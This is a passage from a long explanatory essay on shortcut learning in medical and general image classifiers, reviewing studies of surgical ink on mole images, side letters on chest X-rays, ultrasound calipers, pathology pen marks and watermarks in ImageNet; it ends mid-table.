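Entirely black images gave 0.5, as expected. The 2019 paper calls the 0.711 shocking, partly because 157 German dermatologists had scored 0.67 in an earlier study, but they judged a different set of 100 images, so the comparison is loose. Networks trained on the ISIC images with the large box also reached 0.715 on a separate teaching collection, the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy. This result is stronger because it shows that what the networks learned was not peculiar to one archive, although the two collections may share some biases.

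The second column shows that the background accounted for only part of the result. With the large box and the averaged background, a network could use little except the box's position and, for the biggest lesions, its size, but it still reached 0.598. The original result exceeded chance by 0.211, so roughly half of that margin came from the skin and whatever lay on it. A network given only an outline against an averaged background, with no skin or lesion detail, reached 0.727. Trivedi, Muppalla and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Lesion Detection by exploring bias on Skin Lesion dataset*, objected that rectangular boxes don't preserve a lesion's shape, which doctors use in diagnosis. But when they trained a model on images with masks that kept the shape, it did no better than models trained without clinically meaningful information.

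These experiments provide little direct evidence about ink. A network that cannot see the lesion will use any helpful features at the edges of the picture, but it may rely on them less when the lesion is visible. Ink was also only one of several things left in view.

Bissoto and colleagues checked 2,594 ISIC images and 872 from the Atlas by hand for seven artefacts: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and patches. Each correlated only modestly with malignancy. They suggested that a network might combine several weak cues, but thought it more likely that the network relied on cues that are hard to find, such as slight differences in equipment that a person cannot see.

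A modest correlation does not clear ink of suspicion, though, because correlation across a whole collection is a poor measure for a rare mark. Take 1,000 melanomas and 1,000 moles with ink on 30 of the melanomas and 3 of the moles. The correlation between ink and melanoma is

(30 × 997 − 970 × 3) / √(1,000 × 1,000 × 33 × 1,967) ≈ 0.11,

yet 30 of the 33 inked lesions, or 91%, are melanomas. Ink says almost nothing about the average picture in this collection and a great deal about the few pictures that have it. A collection like this would contribute little ink to the hidden-lesion results and could still produce a classifier that flags inked moles.

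The cropping result does not necessarily contradict Jin and Ghassemi, who found that training on whole images works better than training on the lesion alone. A network trained and tested on whole images from the same collections benefits from any background clue that the training and test images share. The Heidelberg group tested a finished product on new photographs, where those clues may have been misleading.

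### Learned from marked melanomas, or mistaken for pigment?

The paired photographs leave little doubt that ink raised the scores. Winkler and colleagues also made heat maps, which linked the rise in false alarms to the blue markings. They suggested that a predominance of markings in the melanoma training images "may have induced" the association between ink and higher scores. The abstract of *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* gives the size of the training set but not how many of the melanomas and moles in it were inked, so this explanation is still a hypothesis.

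A melanoma classifier could plausibly learn to treat ink as a sign of disease, because doctors mark what they find suspicious and networks can learn a mark from few examples. Bissoto and colleagues showed that skin classifiers will rely on artefacts if these correlate strongly enough with the diagnosis. They selected training images in which seven artefacts, including ink, correlated strongly with one diagnosis, and test images in which the correlation was reversed. An 18-layer network scored an AUC of 0.447 on that test, which is below chance, but 0.722 on ordinary dermoscopic images from the Atlas. The experiment amplified all seven artefacts together, so it does not isolate the effect of ink.

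The rival explanation is that the training images contained too little ink for the network to learn to ignore it, so it classified violet stains using features it had learned from lesions. The 7-point checklist, a standard list of warning signs that dermatologists look for, includes irregular pigment and a blue-whitish veil, which is a hazy bluish area over the lesion. A network that has learned to associate dark or bluish areas with melanoma might respond to violet ink even if its training images included no inked melanomas.

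Some findings fit this account. Rahman and colleagues trained an image generator with a separate control for each sign on the checklist. Turning up pigmentation raised the melanoma score in all 15 classifiers trained on one collection and all six trained on another. On average, it multiplied the predicted odds of melanoma by about 23 in the first group and 55 in the second. But according to a separate network used to score the generated pictures, the same control increased the blue-whitish veil even more than pigmentation. Classifiers evidently respond strongly to some mixture of the two, although the experiment did not include ink. Bissoto and colleagues also found that their network grouped photographs by oval silhouettes, which could come from ink, dark corners, gel bubbles or the borders of large lesions. They judged this by eye from a few selected examples, so it is suggestive at most.

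The effect of the scale bars is harder to explain by resemblance, since a ruled bar looks little like pigment. Unfamiliarity alone cannot explain it, because two of the six bars did no significant damage. Bars from certain manufacturers may have been more common in training images of melanomas, perhaps because particular clinics used them, but this too is a guess without the counts.

Both explanations could be true of the same network. Counting the marked training images by diagnosis would help to separate them, as would retraining with ink equally common on moles and melanomas. If ink still raised scores after that retraining, a learned link between ink and melanoma could not be the whole cause. The evidence from the product itself does not clearly favour either explanation, but it does show that the network had not learned to ignore ink, even after training on more than 120,000 images.

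### Later tests of the same product

Researchers have continued to test Moleanalyzer-pro, but the recent studies do not repeat the comparison of marked with unmarked skin. Zimmermann and colleagues found a sensitivity of 91.9% and a specificity of 87.8% on first photographs, which shows that the product works well under standardised conditions in Heidelberg. In *Robustness of a convolutional neural network trained on dermoscopic images*, Vollmer, Winkler and colleagues (2025) tested it on 350 lesions, using ordinary close-up photographs as well as dermoscopic ones. That change of input is difficult, but it is different from adding ink to the skin.

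Miller and colleagues got much worse results when they tested version 3.4.1.0 on 373 lesions at two Australian clinics. Sensitivity was 63.2%, specificity was about 54%, and the AUC was close to 0.61 at both sites. The specificity is not far from the 45.8% for inked moles in Heidelberg, but ink would be a poor explanation for the Australian results, because it raised scores in Heidelberg and should have raised sensitivity too. A more obvious difference is that the Australian doctors had found every lesion suspicious enough to remove, which makes the cases harder.

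The newest of the tested networks is hard to identify. The 2021 scale-bar study reports more than 150,000 training images, but Vollmer and colleagues report 129,487 four years later, so a later publication does not necessarily mean a larger training set. No published comparison shows that current versions are less affected by ink.

FotoFinder still treats artefacts as a possibility. Its product page for *Moleanalyzer pro* advertises a heat map, available only in the online version, that is meant to help doctors see whether artefacts have influenced a score. The doctor has to notice the problem and decide how far to trust the score. The ink study recommended the simpler approach of keeping markings out of pictures intended for a classifier. Clinicians using the smartphone app in *Lux DermAI Clinical Dermatology Acquisition Through Quality Driven Image Collection* (2026) are likewise instructed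 not to mark a lesion before they photograph it.

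## What do letters on X-rays, measuring marks on ultrasound and pen on pathology slides do?

A radiographer has to place the side letter before taking an X-ray, whereas a dermatologist can photograph a mole before drawing on the skin. The lead L or R has nothing to do with disease, but *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, which describes a prototype for detecting COVID-19, suggests several ways it could correlate with a diagnosis. Some X-rays have no letter because staff left it out or someone cropped it off, and the typeface varies. Hospitals in a region with many COVID-19 cases might use machines that add the letter automatically. Patients with COVID-19 also often lie face down, which makes it more practical to put the letter on the detector. A heat map for one such patient showed that the prototype relied heavily on the R.

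### Recognising the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai and a network in Indiana. They trained one neural network to identify which system an X-ray came from. On X-rays held back from training, it correctly classified 22,050 of 22,062 from the NIH (99.95%), 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai (99.98%) and 737 of 771 from Indiana (95.6%).

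To find out where the clues were, they divided each picture into 49 regions and calculated how strongly each region pointed to a hospital system. In a sample of 100 NIH X-rays, about 36 of the 49 regions, on average, each identified the NIH with at least 95% certainty. The corners contributed most, and on individual X-rays the heat maps picked out the metal token with the side letter. The letter therefore made the hospital easy to recognise, but the network could apparently manage without it. Zech and colleagues suspected slight differences in equipment, image processing and file compression. (The calculation may overstate how widely the clues were spread, because by the last layer of a network the value for one region also draws on the parts of the picture around it.)

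The hospital an X-ray came from helps predict pneumonia because the rates were so different. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. The odds of pneumonia were therefore about 43 times as high for an X-ray from Mount Sinai as for one from the NIH. This makes a letter in Mount Sinai's style evidence of pneumonia in this data, although the letter only marks left or right.

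In the two larger collections together, 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and 80% of those without it came from the NIH. A program that ignored the lungs and scored every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one would have an AUC of

(0.91 + 0.80)/2 ≈ 0.86,

counting ties as half. Zech and colleagues got 0.861 when they tried this on their test set. Part of the difference in rates was real, since most of Mount Sinai's X-rays were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Part of it came from the labels. The software that read Mount Sinai's reports counted pneumonia as present whenever a radiologist explicitly mentioned it as a possibility.

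A pneumonia classifier trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the two systems combined and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. It ranked patients in Indiana about as well as it ranked patients within either of its own hospital systems, where its AUC was 0.805 for Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 for the NIH alone. The combined AUC was higher because the classifier could also tell the two systems apart, which didn't help in Indiana.

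Classifiers trained on a single system lost accuracy too. The one trained at Mount Sinai fell from 0.802 to 0.717 at the NIH, and the one trained at the NIH fell from 0.750 to 0.695 at Mount Sinai. Neither was significantly worse in Indiana, though the collection there had only 39 pneumonia cases.

Hospitals differ in many ways besides their pneumonia rates, so Zech and colleagues also varied the rates on purpose. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each system, and kept the overall rate at about 5% while changing how the cases were divided:

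| Pneumonia rate in training (Mount Sinai / NIH) | AUC, same two systems | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

With equal rates, the classifier did equally well on images from the training hospitals and from Indiana. Unequal rates raised its score at the training hospitals and seem to have lowered it in Indiana, from 0.732 to 0.641, as expected if the network learned less about lungs when the hospital explained more of the labels. The drop in Indiana is less certain than the rise because the 95% confidence intervals for the two Indiana scores overlap.

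This is good evidence that the pneumonia classifiers relied on which hospital an X-ray came from, but it does not show that they used the letter. A separate network identified the hospital, and Zech and colleagues did not erase or swap any letters to see whether a pneumonia score changed. Erasing the letters might have changed very little, since most of the image could be used to identify the hospital.

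Training on images from a single hospital does not necessarily avoid the problem. Another network separated Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency X-rays without error in 6,254 test images. The researchers inspected the images and found that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers. The emergency X-rays were stored with inverted colours and had distinctive text giving the side of the body and noting the use of a portable scanner. Pneumonia rates also differed, at 41.1% for inpatients and 32.8% for emergency patients.

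### Swapping the letters on COVID-19 X-rays

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, swapped the side letters on X-rays. They trained networks in the same way as several published COVID-19 detectors. The positive X-rays came from a public collection of 408 images from journal figures and websites, and the negative X-rays came from the NIH, so any consistent difference between the two sources matched the label perfectly. The side letters differed in style between the sources, and arrows and other annotations appeared only in the COVID-19 source. Heat maps highlighted all of these marks.

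To test the effect of the letters directly, DeGrave and colleagues took one COVID-19-positive and one COVID-19-negative X-ray and swapped the patches that contained the letters. The predicted log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image, which divided the odds by about 280, and rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplied the odds by about a million. A millionfold increase in the odds would raise a predicted probability of 0.01% to about 99%.

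Cutting and pasting any patch could change a network's output, so they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. No random patch lowered the positive image's score as much as the letter did, and only about 4 of the 1,000 raised the negative image's score as much. With this control, the swap is much stronger evidence than a heat map that the network relies on the letter. But the experiment used only one pair of X-rays, so it does not show how often a letter would change a diagnosis.

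The letters were only one of several shortcuts. Patients' shoulders tended to be at the upper edge of the positive X-rays and slightly lower in the negative ones. Moving the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top corners raised the log odds by 6.57. When DeGrave and colleagues tested the networks on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, the networks lost half of their predictive performance, but we can't tell how much of that loss was due to letters. They warned that testing at another hospital can miss a shortcut. For example, patient positioning also differed between positive and negative X-rays in Valencia, so it could still have helped the networks there.

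At least one of the models they criticised, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, according to Imaging Technology News, possibly for research only. DeGrave told the outlet that clinical use of such models was probably "rare or nonexistent", because most diagnoses relied on laboratory tests.

Classifiers often become less accurate at other hospitals, but letters on the X-rays are not necessarily the cause. In *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier that detected fractures with an AUC of 0.93 on X-rays from its own hospital. On two outside collections it scored 0.51 and 0.55, barely better than chance. They mention hospital tokens as a known shortcut, but their experiment compared two kinds of training labels and did not isolate the effect of any mark.

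*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* isolates the effect of text, though on an easier task. The researchers trained networks to recognise the direction in which the X-rays passed through the chest, which staff sometimes write on the image. A network trained on the original images became significantly less accurate when the researchers removed the text from the test images, but networks trained on images without text did well.

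Networks do not always use the letters, though. Costa da Silva, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Equine radiograph classification using deep convolutional neural networks*, trained a network to sort X-rays of racehorses' legs into 48 standard views, including left and right. Only 19% of the images had a side letter. The network chose the correct view for 84% of the images, or 98% ignoring confusion between left and right. Heat maps pointed to the shape of the joints rather than the letters. From the published percentages, the network was right on about 77% of the images with a letter and 86% of those without, so the letters evidently did not help it much.

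In two studies of human limbs that Costa da Silva and colleagues cite, 99% of the X-rays had side letters, and the letters did affect classification. In one of the studies, two-thirds of the misclassified images had no letter. A plausible reason for the difference is that a network can use letters to classify nearly every image when almost all of them have one, but has to find another way to classify the rest when only a fifth do.

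### Crosses and text on ultrasound

An ultrasound operator moves the probe until the right view appears, freezes the picture, then adds measuring crosses, called calipers, and often text that names the view. These marks often lie directly over the anatomy, so cropping cannot remove them the way it removed ink from the Heidelberg mole photographs. A program that assists during the scan has to work on images without these marks, because the operator has not added them yet.

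Mikolaj and colleagues measured how text and calipers affected a network that sorted fetal ultrasound scans into head, abdomen, thigh bone and other. They trained it on 2,830 images that all had these marks. It was 97.0% accurate on new images with marks and 85.6% accurate on images without them. But the two test sets contained different images, and the unmarked ones were of lower quality because operators measure on their best pictures.

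When the researchers trained a second set of networks on images with the marks removed, accuracy on the unmarked scans rose to about 94% with the better removal methods. The marks therefore accounted for roughly 8 of the 11 missing percentage points, and the poorer images may account for the rest. Removing the marks did not improve accuracy on unmarked scans from another country, where the original network had scored 80.5%. Those scans included earlier stages of pregnancy and a different mix of "other" views, so the marks were probably not the main difficulty there.

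Marks seem less likely to matter in segmentation, where a network has to outline an organ pixel by pixel. A caliper may show that a head is present, but two crosses do not trace its edge. Lin, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation*, tested this with 3,775 fetal scans. They scored each outline with the Dice coefficient,

2 × (area of overlap) / (sum of the two areas),

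which is 100% for identical outlines and 0% for outlines that do not overlap. They compared the network's outlines with a doctor's, first on the original test images and then on the same images with the marks painted over.

The painting could itself have disturbed the network, but a second experiment avoided that problem. Lin and colleagues had 110 screen recordings from one hospital in which the operator froze the picture and then added the marks. The anatomy on the screen stayed the same throughout. They compared the network's outline at the start of the marking with its outline at the end:

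| View | Dice with marks | Dice with marks painted over | Agreement before and after marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 77.0% | 70.9% | 89.1% |
| Abdomen | 82.1% | 78.9% | 94.8% |
| Thigh bone | 93.8% | 91.8% | 91.5% |
| Cervix | 76.3% | 71.8% | 82.4% |

A network that ignored the marks would score 100% in the last column. A network trained on cleaned images came closer, scoring between 95.4% and 98.5%. These figures measure stability rather than accuracy, because nobody drew a correct outline for the recordings. Still, the marks changed the result on otherwise identical pictures. The typical error was a false negative, in which the network failed to outline an organ that was there. The losses of 2 to 6 points on the test images are small compared with the effect of ink on mole classifiers.

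### Finding a nodule without its calipers

The effect is much larger when the marks show where to look. Doctors who measure a lump, or nodule, in the thyroid gland usually put two or four caliper marks around its edge. In *Texture Synthesis Based Thyroid Nodule Detection From Medical Ultrasound Images*, Yao, Yan and colleagues (2020) trained a network to find these nodules on 1,791 archived scans with caliper marks. For the test, they collected 668 unmarked scans and had clinicians add caliper marks to a copy of each.

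A nodule counted as found if the network's box overlapped the correct box by at least 40% (the shared area divided by the total area the two boxes covered). The network found 98.2% of the nodules when the scans had calipers and 41.4% when they didn't. Mean average precision, which also accounts for false detections and has a maximum of 100, fell from 98.0 to 24.1. A network trained on scans from which software had removed the calipers scored 84.3 on the unmarked test scans, so the nodules were detectable without calipers.

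This is about as clear as a paired-image test can be, because the marks were real and the scans were otherwise the same. The detector would have looked nearly perfect to a developer who had only archived scans to test on.

Yao and colleagues also trained a network to detect whether a small crop from a scan contained a nodule. They added artificial calipers to the training crops without nodules, so that the presence of calipers alone would not indicate a nodule. The network's accuracy was 98.4% when all the test crops had calipers, 76.7% when only the crops with nodules had them, and 64.5% when none did. The drop from 76.7% to 64.5% means the network missed about 215 more of the 896 nodules when their calipers were removed. Perhaps the network could detect a difference between the artificial calipers and the real ones. If so, adding a mark to both classes removes the shortcut only if the network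 cannot tell the marks apart.

Calipers do less harm when they are equally common in both classes. Christiansen, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Ultrasound image analysis using deep neural networks*, trained a classifier to separate benign from malignant ovarian tumours. About 80% of the images in each group had calipers. Sensitivity was 88.8% on images with calipers and 89.6% on images without them, and specificity was 79.1% and 82.4%. The differences were not significant. The comparison used different images rather than the same images with and without calipers, so it could have missed a small effect, but there is no sign of the collapse in performance that Yao and colleagues saw. The task was also different. Calipers show where a tumour is, which is most of what a detector has to find, but this classifier only had to judge whether the tumour was malignant, which calipers don't show.

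In *Ovarian tumor diagnosis using deep convolutional neural networks*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained the same kind of network on 1,613 ovarian scans, once with the marks and once after another network had removed them. Removal raised sensitivity for malignant tumours from 71.5% to 86.7% and the AUC from 0.909 to 0.941. A network that uses marks as a shortcut normally does better on marked images, at least when the test images come from the same collection, so this improvement suggests instead that the marks hid tissue or drew the network's focus away from it, or that the removal step improved the images in some other way. Heat maps from the network trained with marks did highlight irrelevant areas more often.

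Breast ultrasound has had less direct testing. *BUSClean*, a program for preparing such scans, warns that a network could learn to draw a lesion's boundary between the calipers instead of learning to find the lesion. It lists several papers that used BUSI, a popular public collection, without mentioning filtering out images with calipers. The thyroid results make this concern reasonable, but *BUSClean* does not measure how much those networks depended on calipers. Some developers take precautions anyway. *AI enhanced diagnostic accuracy and workload reduction in hepatocellular carcinoma screening* describes a model built to remove measuring marks from liver scans before training.

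### Pen and dye on pathology slides

Pathologists often outline the cancerous part of a slide in pen, for example to show which tissue should go for molecular tests. A classifier trained on these slides could learn to associate ink with cancer. *SliDL*, which presents a set of tools for processing slides, gives the example of a network that "may simply learn to recognise the presence of a pen mark" on slides with cancer.

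Much of the pathology literature assumes that pen marks cause this kind of harm, but few studies measure it. The nerve tumour study *Foundation artificial intelligence models enable high-accuracy diagnostic differentiation of hybrid neurofibroma/schwannoma* comes close to a natural example. Pen marks remained in the training images of one tumour type because the cropping was incomplete, while the test images had other faults, such as blur. The researchers blamed mismatched artefacts for much of the drop in performance but did not test the pen marks separately.

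The most direct experiment used printed digits instead of pen. *Generalization of vision pre-trained models for histopathology* placed the correct label, 0 for normal tissue or 1 for tumour, on each training image. Given a tumour image with a 0 on it, the trained network classified it as normal, and the heat map was concentrated on the digit. This shows that a slide classifier can ignore tissue in favour of a mark. The case is extreme because every training image had a digit and the digit was always right, whereas real pen marks appear on some slides, vary in shape and do not always indicate cancer.

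The way slide classifiers process images may also protect them from pen marks. A scanned slide is too large for a network to process at once, so software cuts it into small tiles and discards those without tissue. In *Weakly supervised detection and classification of basal cell carcinoma*, every slide had handwritten index marks, some as large as the tissue. The tiling software did not detect the marks as tissue, so they never entered the training data. This works for writing on bare glass, but a line drawn across the tissue is harder to exclude without losing the tissue under it.

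The dye on the edges of a specimen presents the same difficulty because it adheres to the tissue. Its colour could identify a laboratory or a type of operation, and the amount could depend on the specimen's size. These possibilities justify testing for a shortcut but don't show that one exists. *Quality control stress test for deep learning-based diagnostic model in digital pathology* reports that synthetic artefacts of any type, added to slides from four institutions, could substantially reduce the accuracy of a prostate cancer detector if they were severe enough. This is of limited help in identifying shortcuts, because an artefact that covers tissue can cause errors even in a network that has never associated it with a diagnosis. Testing for a shortcut would require adding pen or dye beside the tissue, without covering it, and checking whether the score moved towards cancer.

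### Turning the marks into labels

An outline is dangerous as a shortcut because it records where an expert saw cancer, but that also makes it valuable as a label. Drawing outlines on a computer is slow, and pathology archives already hold many slides outlined in pen. In *Overcoming an annotation hurdle*, Schüffler, Yarlagadda and colleagues (2021) wrote software that finds the pen line on a scanned slide, fills in the area inside it and saves that area as a digital label. On 319 slides, its results had a Dice coefficient of 94.2%. The software processed all of them in 15 minutes, compared with 5 hours for manual annotation on a computer. Handwritten text on the slides did not interfere with the process.

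The 94.2% measures how well the software recovered the pen annotations, not how well the pathologist's line followed the cancer. An outline drawn to collect tissue for a molecular test might be rough or leave out a small tumour elsewhere on the slide. The ink also remains in the picture after the software copies it, so a network trained on those pictures and labels could learn to find the pen line and fill it in, as the software does. To prevent this, the developers would have to remove the line or keep it out of the training tiles.

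Calipers can also serve as labels. For *Whole-examination AI estimation of fetal biometrics from 20-week ultrasound scans* (2024), researchers trained a small network, CaliperNet, to extract caliper positions from about 40,000 images, which were too many to record by hand. Software updates to the ultrasound machines had changed how the calipers looked, and some calipers overlapped with text, which made extraction harder.

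*Deep-Learning Algorithm for Indeterminate Thyroid Nodules* (2026) uses calipers to prepare the images. One network finds the calipers that the technologist placed, and their coordinates define a box that isolates the nodule from the rest of the scan. This is a legitimate design if a technologist always measures the nodule first. But the system depends on a person to find the nodule, and its accuracy doesn't measure how well it would do on unmarked scans.

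## What do watermarks in photograph collections do to general image classifiers?

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers have long used to compare classifiers on 20 kinds of object, such as horses, cars and boats. About a fifth of its horse pictures have a photographer's source tag at the bottom, usually on the left. Lapuschkin and colleagues, who compared how two classifiers recognised the horses, report that nobody noticed the tags for almost a decade.

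The older classifier used Fisher vectors, a method that describes the edges in many small patches of a picture. It summarises these descriptions separately for the whole picture, three strips and four quarters, and a linear rule weighs all the summaries. The other classifier was a deep neural network. They scored almost equally on horses, with an average precision of 80.5% for the older classifier and 81.6% for the network. (Average precision is 100% if a classifier ranks every picture of a horse above every picture without one.) The older classifier was far behind on other animals, with 42% against the network's 76% for dogs and 50% against 74% for sheep.

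When Lapuschkin and colleagues erased the tag from a horse picture, the older classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the classifier's output changed from "car" to "horse". These are selected examples, but the classifier's average heat map for horses also highlighted the corner with the tag. The tag cannot account for the whole score, because four-fifths of the horse pictures have no tag. Many of those show riding competitions, and the classifier also relied on the hurdles.

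Erasing the tag barely changed the deep network's output, and its heat maps highlighted the horse and rider. This doesn't show that deep networks ignore source tags, because the two classifiers differed in more than depth. The network was first trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection with classes for zebras and sorrel horses, so it could recognise horse-like animals before it was trained on PASCAL VOC. That later training used the 2012 edition, not the 2007 edition with the known tags. Lapuschkin and colleagues also suggest that the older classifier's division of each picture into strips and quarters made it more likely to rely on one corner.

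Deep networks can learn such marks, as the experiments with watermarked zebras showed. When the researchers clustered this network's heat maps, they found that it also had a shortcut of its own. It recognised aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding that software had added to make the pictures square.

### Watermarked cartons in ImageNet

The version of ImageNet that most researchers use has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes and another 50,000 photographs for validation. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found that many training pictures of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the middle, naming a carton factory or someone to contact there. None of the carton pictures in the validation set has one.

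In the earlier examples, a random split put the mark in both the training and the test pictures, so the shortcut raised the test score. Here the shortcut did not help in the test. ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, recognised only 48% of the validation cartons, compared with 76% of all validation pictures. The low score could have been a warning, but a class can be difficult for many reasons.

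To test for the shortcut, Li and colleagues made ImageNet-W, a copy of the validation set with a half-transparent white watermark across the middle of every picture. The text is the Chinese word for "shortcut", repeated three times. They used two main measures:

IN-W Gap = accuracy with the watermark − accuracy without it

Carton Gap = accuracy on cartons with the watermark − accuracy on cartons without it

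The IN-W Gap and the Carton Gap would both be zero for a classifier that ignored the watermark. A classifier that has learned to associate the watermark with cartons should have a negative IN-W Gap and a positive Carton Gap, because the watermark makes it more likely to choose "carton" whether or not that is correct.

ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points. The average IN-W Gap in the main comparison was −10.7 points. That average depends heavily on which models were in the comparison: seven were versions of ResNet-50, which lost 19 points on average, while the others lost about 6. Some of the results were:

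| Model | Accuracy without watermark | IN-W Gap | Carton Gap | Rise in average "carton" probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | −26.7 | +40 | 7.56 |
| ViT-L/16 | 79.6% | −6.2 | +34 | 0.82 |
| MAE (ViT-H/14) | 86.9% | −3.5 | +30 | 0.43 |
| SWAG (ViT-H/14) | 88.5% | −3.1 | +18 | 0.35 |
| CLIP (ViT-L/14) | 76.5% | −4.4 | +12 | 0.01 |
| CLIP (ViT-H/14) | 77.9% | −3.6 | +16 | 0.03 |

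All differences are in percentage points. Models whose names begin with ViT are vision transformers, a newer design than ResNet-50. MAE was first trained to fill in hidden parts of ImageNet pictures, SWAG was trained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures, and CLIP was trained to match web pictures with their captions.

The larger models lost much less accuracy, but most still recognised cartons far more often when the watermark was there. MAE lost only 3.5 points overall but gained 30 on cartons, so a model with a small IN-W Gap can still use the shortcut.

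The Carton Gap is a more specific measure, because covering part of a picture would rarely make a carton easier to recognise. It is also coarse, since the validation set has only 50 cartons and each picture counts for two percentage points. ResNet-50 recognised 24 of them without the watermark and 44 with it, but the smaller CLIP model's gain of 12 points comes from only six pictures. Li and colleagues repeated the test on ImageNetV2, a newer set with ten cartons. There the smaller CLIP model recognised no more cartons with the watermark than without it, and the larger one recognised three more.

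Still, CLIP could have learned the link between watermarks and cartons without any training on ImageNet's labels. Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in LAION, a public collection of up to two billion captioned pictures used to train some versions of CLIP. Collecting more pictures from the web does not weaken the link if it is present across the web.

### Where the lost accuracy went

It would be natural to assume that ResNet-50 lost 26.7 points because it classified that many more pictures as cartons. The probabilities suggest otherwise. The average probability that it gave to "carton", over all the pictures, rose by 7.56 points to 7.63%. Suppose that "carton" was the top answer for a share q of the pictures, with an average probability m on those pictures. Then

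q × m ≤ 7.63%.

For "carton" to explain the whole loss, q would have to be at least 26.7%, so m could be at most 29%. To explain half the loss, m could be at most 57%. An average as low as 29% for a winning answer is possible but seems unlikely, so a good part of the loss probably came from predictions of other classes. There is little doubt about the smaller CLIP model, which lost 4.4 points even though its average "carton" probability was still only about 0.07% with the watermark. The same calculation gives an m of at most 1.6%, so "carton" can explain almost none of that loss.

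Some of the loss must come from the way the watermark hides or disturbs the picture. On a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, each character is 36 pixels high, and the line of text occupies about 15% of the area. The strokes are thin and half-transparent, though, so much of what is behind them remains visible. Li and colleagues also tried other texts in the same place, all on ResNet-50:

| Text of the watermark | IN-W Gap | Carton Gap |
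|---|---|---|
| "Shortcut" three times in Chinese | −26.6 | +40 |
| "Shortcut" twice in Korean | −12.3 | +34 |
| "Shortcut" in Arabic | −7.8 | +4 |
| "Shortcut" in English | −6.4 | +8 |
| The numbers one to six in Chinese | −6.1 | +22 |
| The letters a to l | −5.5 | +4 |
| "Shortcut" in Japanese | −2.7 | +18 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the presence of a watermark matters more than its content. This is true of the text's meaning, since no text in the table relates to cartons. But the text's appearance matters a great deal, because the losses differ tenfold. Li and colleagues note that the effect is stronger for complex characters, which look more like the watermarks on the training cartons.

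Complex characters also hide more of the picture. The six characters of the standard watermark have 57 strokes in total, while the Chinese numbers from one to six have 19. Replacing one text with the other therefore changes both the resemblance to the training watermarks and the amount of white on the picture. The letters and the Arabic word suggest that a line of text with little connection to cartons lowers the result by roughly 5 to 8 points. A better control would be a pattern as dense as the standard watermark that doesn't look like writing.

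### Other classes that respond to the watermark

Chinese writing also affects the scores of classes other than "carton". Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, tested 20 networks trained on ImageNet, ranging from AlexNet to vision transformers. They added a random string of seven characters at a random position in each of 998 pictures, and did this separately for Chinese characters, Latin letters, Hindi characters and digits.

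A network trained on ImageNet has one output for each of the 1,000 classes. For each output, Bykov and colleagues computed the AUC for telling the marked pictures from the clean ones. An output that always falls when the mark appears has an AUC of 0, which shows a response to the mark just as clearly as an AUC of 1, so they defined sensitivity as

d = max(AUC, 1 − AUC).

Chinese characters had a much stronger effect than Latin letters, Hindi characters or digits. The outputs that rose most for those three belonged to classes such as "web site" and "book jacket", where writing is part of the object. For Chinese characters, they included "carton", "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe". Nearly all the networks had outputs that were highly sensitive to Chinese characters, and GoogLeNet, a network from 2015, had 285 such outputs. Some outputs reliably fell when the characters appeared.

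These 285 outputs can be sensitive to watermarks without GoogLeNet classifying watermarked pictures into the corresponding classes. Suppose the output for "apron" is always between −3 and −2 on clean pictures and between 0 and 1 on marked ones, while the winning class has an output of 15. The AUC for "apron" is then 1, but no prediction changes. As Bykov and colleagues suggest, the sensitive outputs could explain some of the accuracy loss in ImageNet-W that "carton" predictions do not account for, but someone would have to count which wrong answers the networks gave to establish that.

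It is also unclear how the other classes became sensitive. Their training pictures may contain watermarks, since monitors, brooms, aprons and safes are all goods that a seller might photograph and watermark, much like cartons. Counting the watermarks in those pictures would test this. Dense strokes might also resemble some texture that the networks associate with these objects.

### Ninety apples

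In *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022) wrote a program that changes a picture as little as possible until a classifier assigns it to a chosen class. When the chosen class was "Granny Smith", a green apple, the program added shapes like lettering to the pictures. The researchers then looked through the 1,300 training pictures of Granny Smiths and found watermarks on 90 of them (7%), including 53 from iStockphoto, a seller of stock photographs. Other classes had watermarks too, but only Granny Smiths seemed to have the same watermark on so many pictures.

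Boreiko and colleagues added an imitation of the iStockphoto watermark to the test pictures and ran three classifiers on them. They report precision, the share of the pictures classified as Granny Smith that really show one, and recall, which is another name for sensitivity. Their percentages fit a test set with 30 Granny Smiths, which gives these counts:

| Classifier | Accuracy over all classes | Granny Smiths recognised (of 30) | Other pictures classified as Granny Smith |
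|---|---|---|---|
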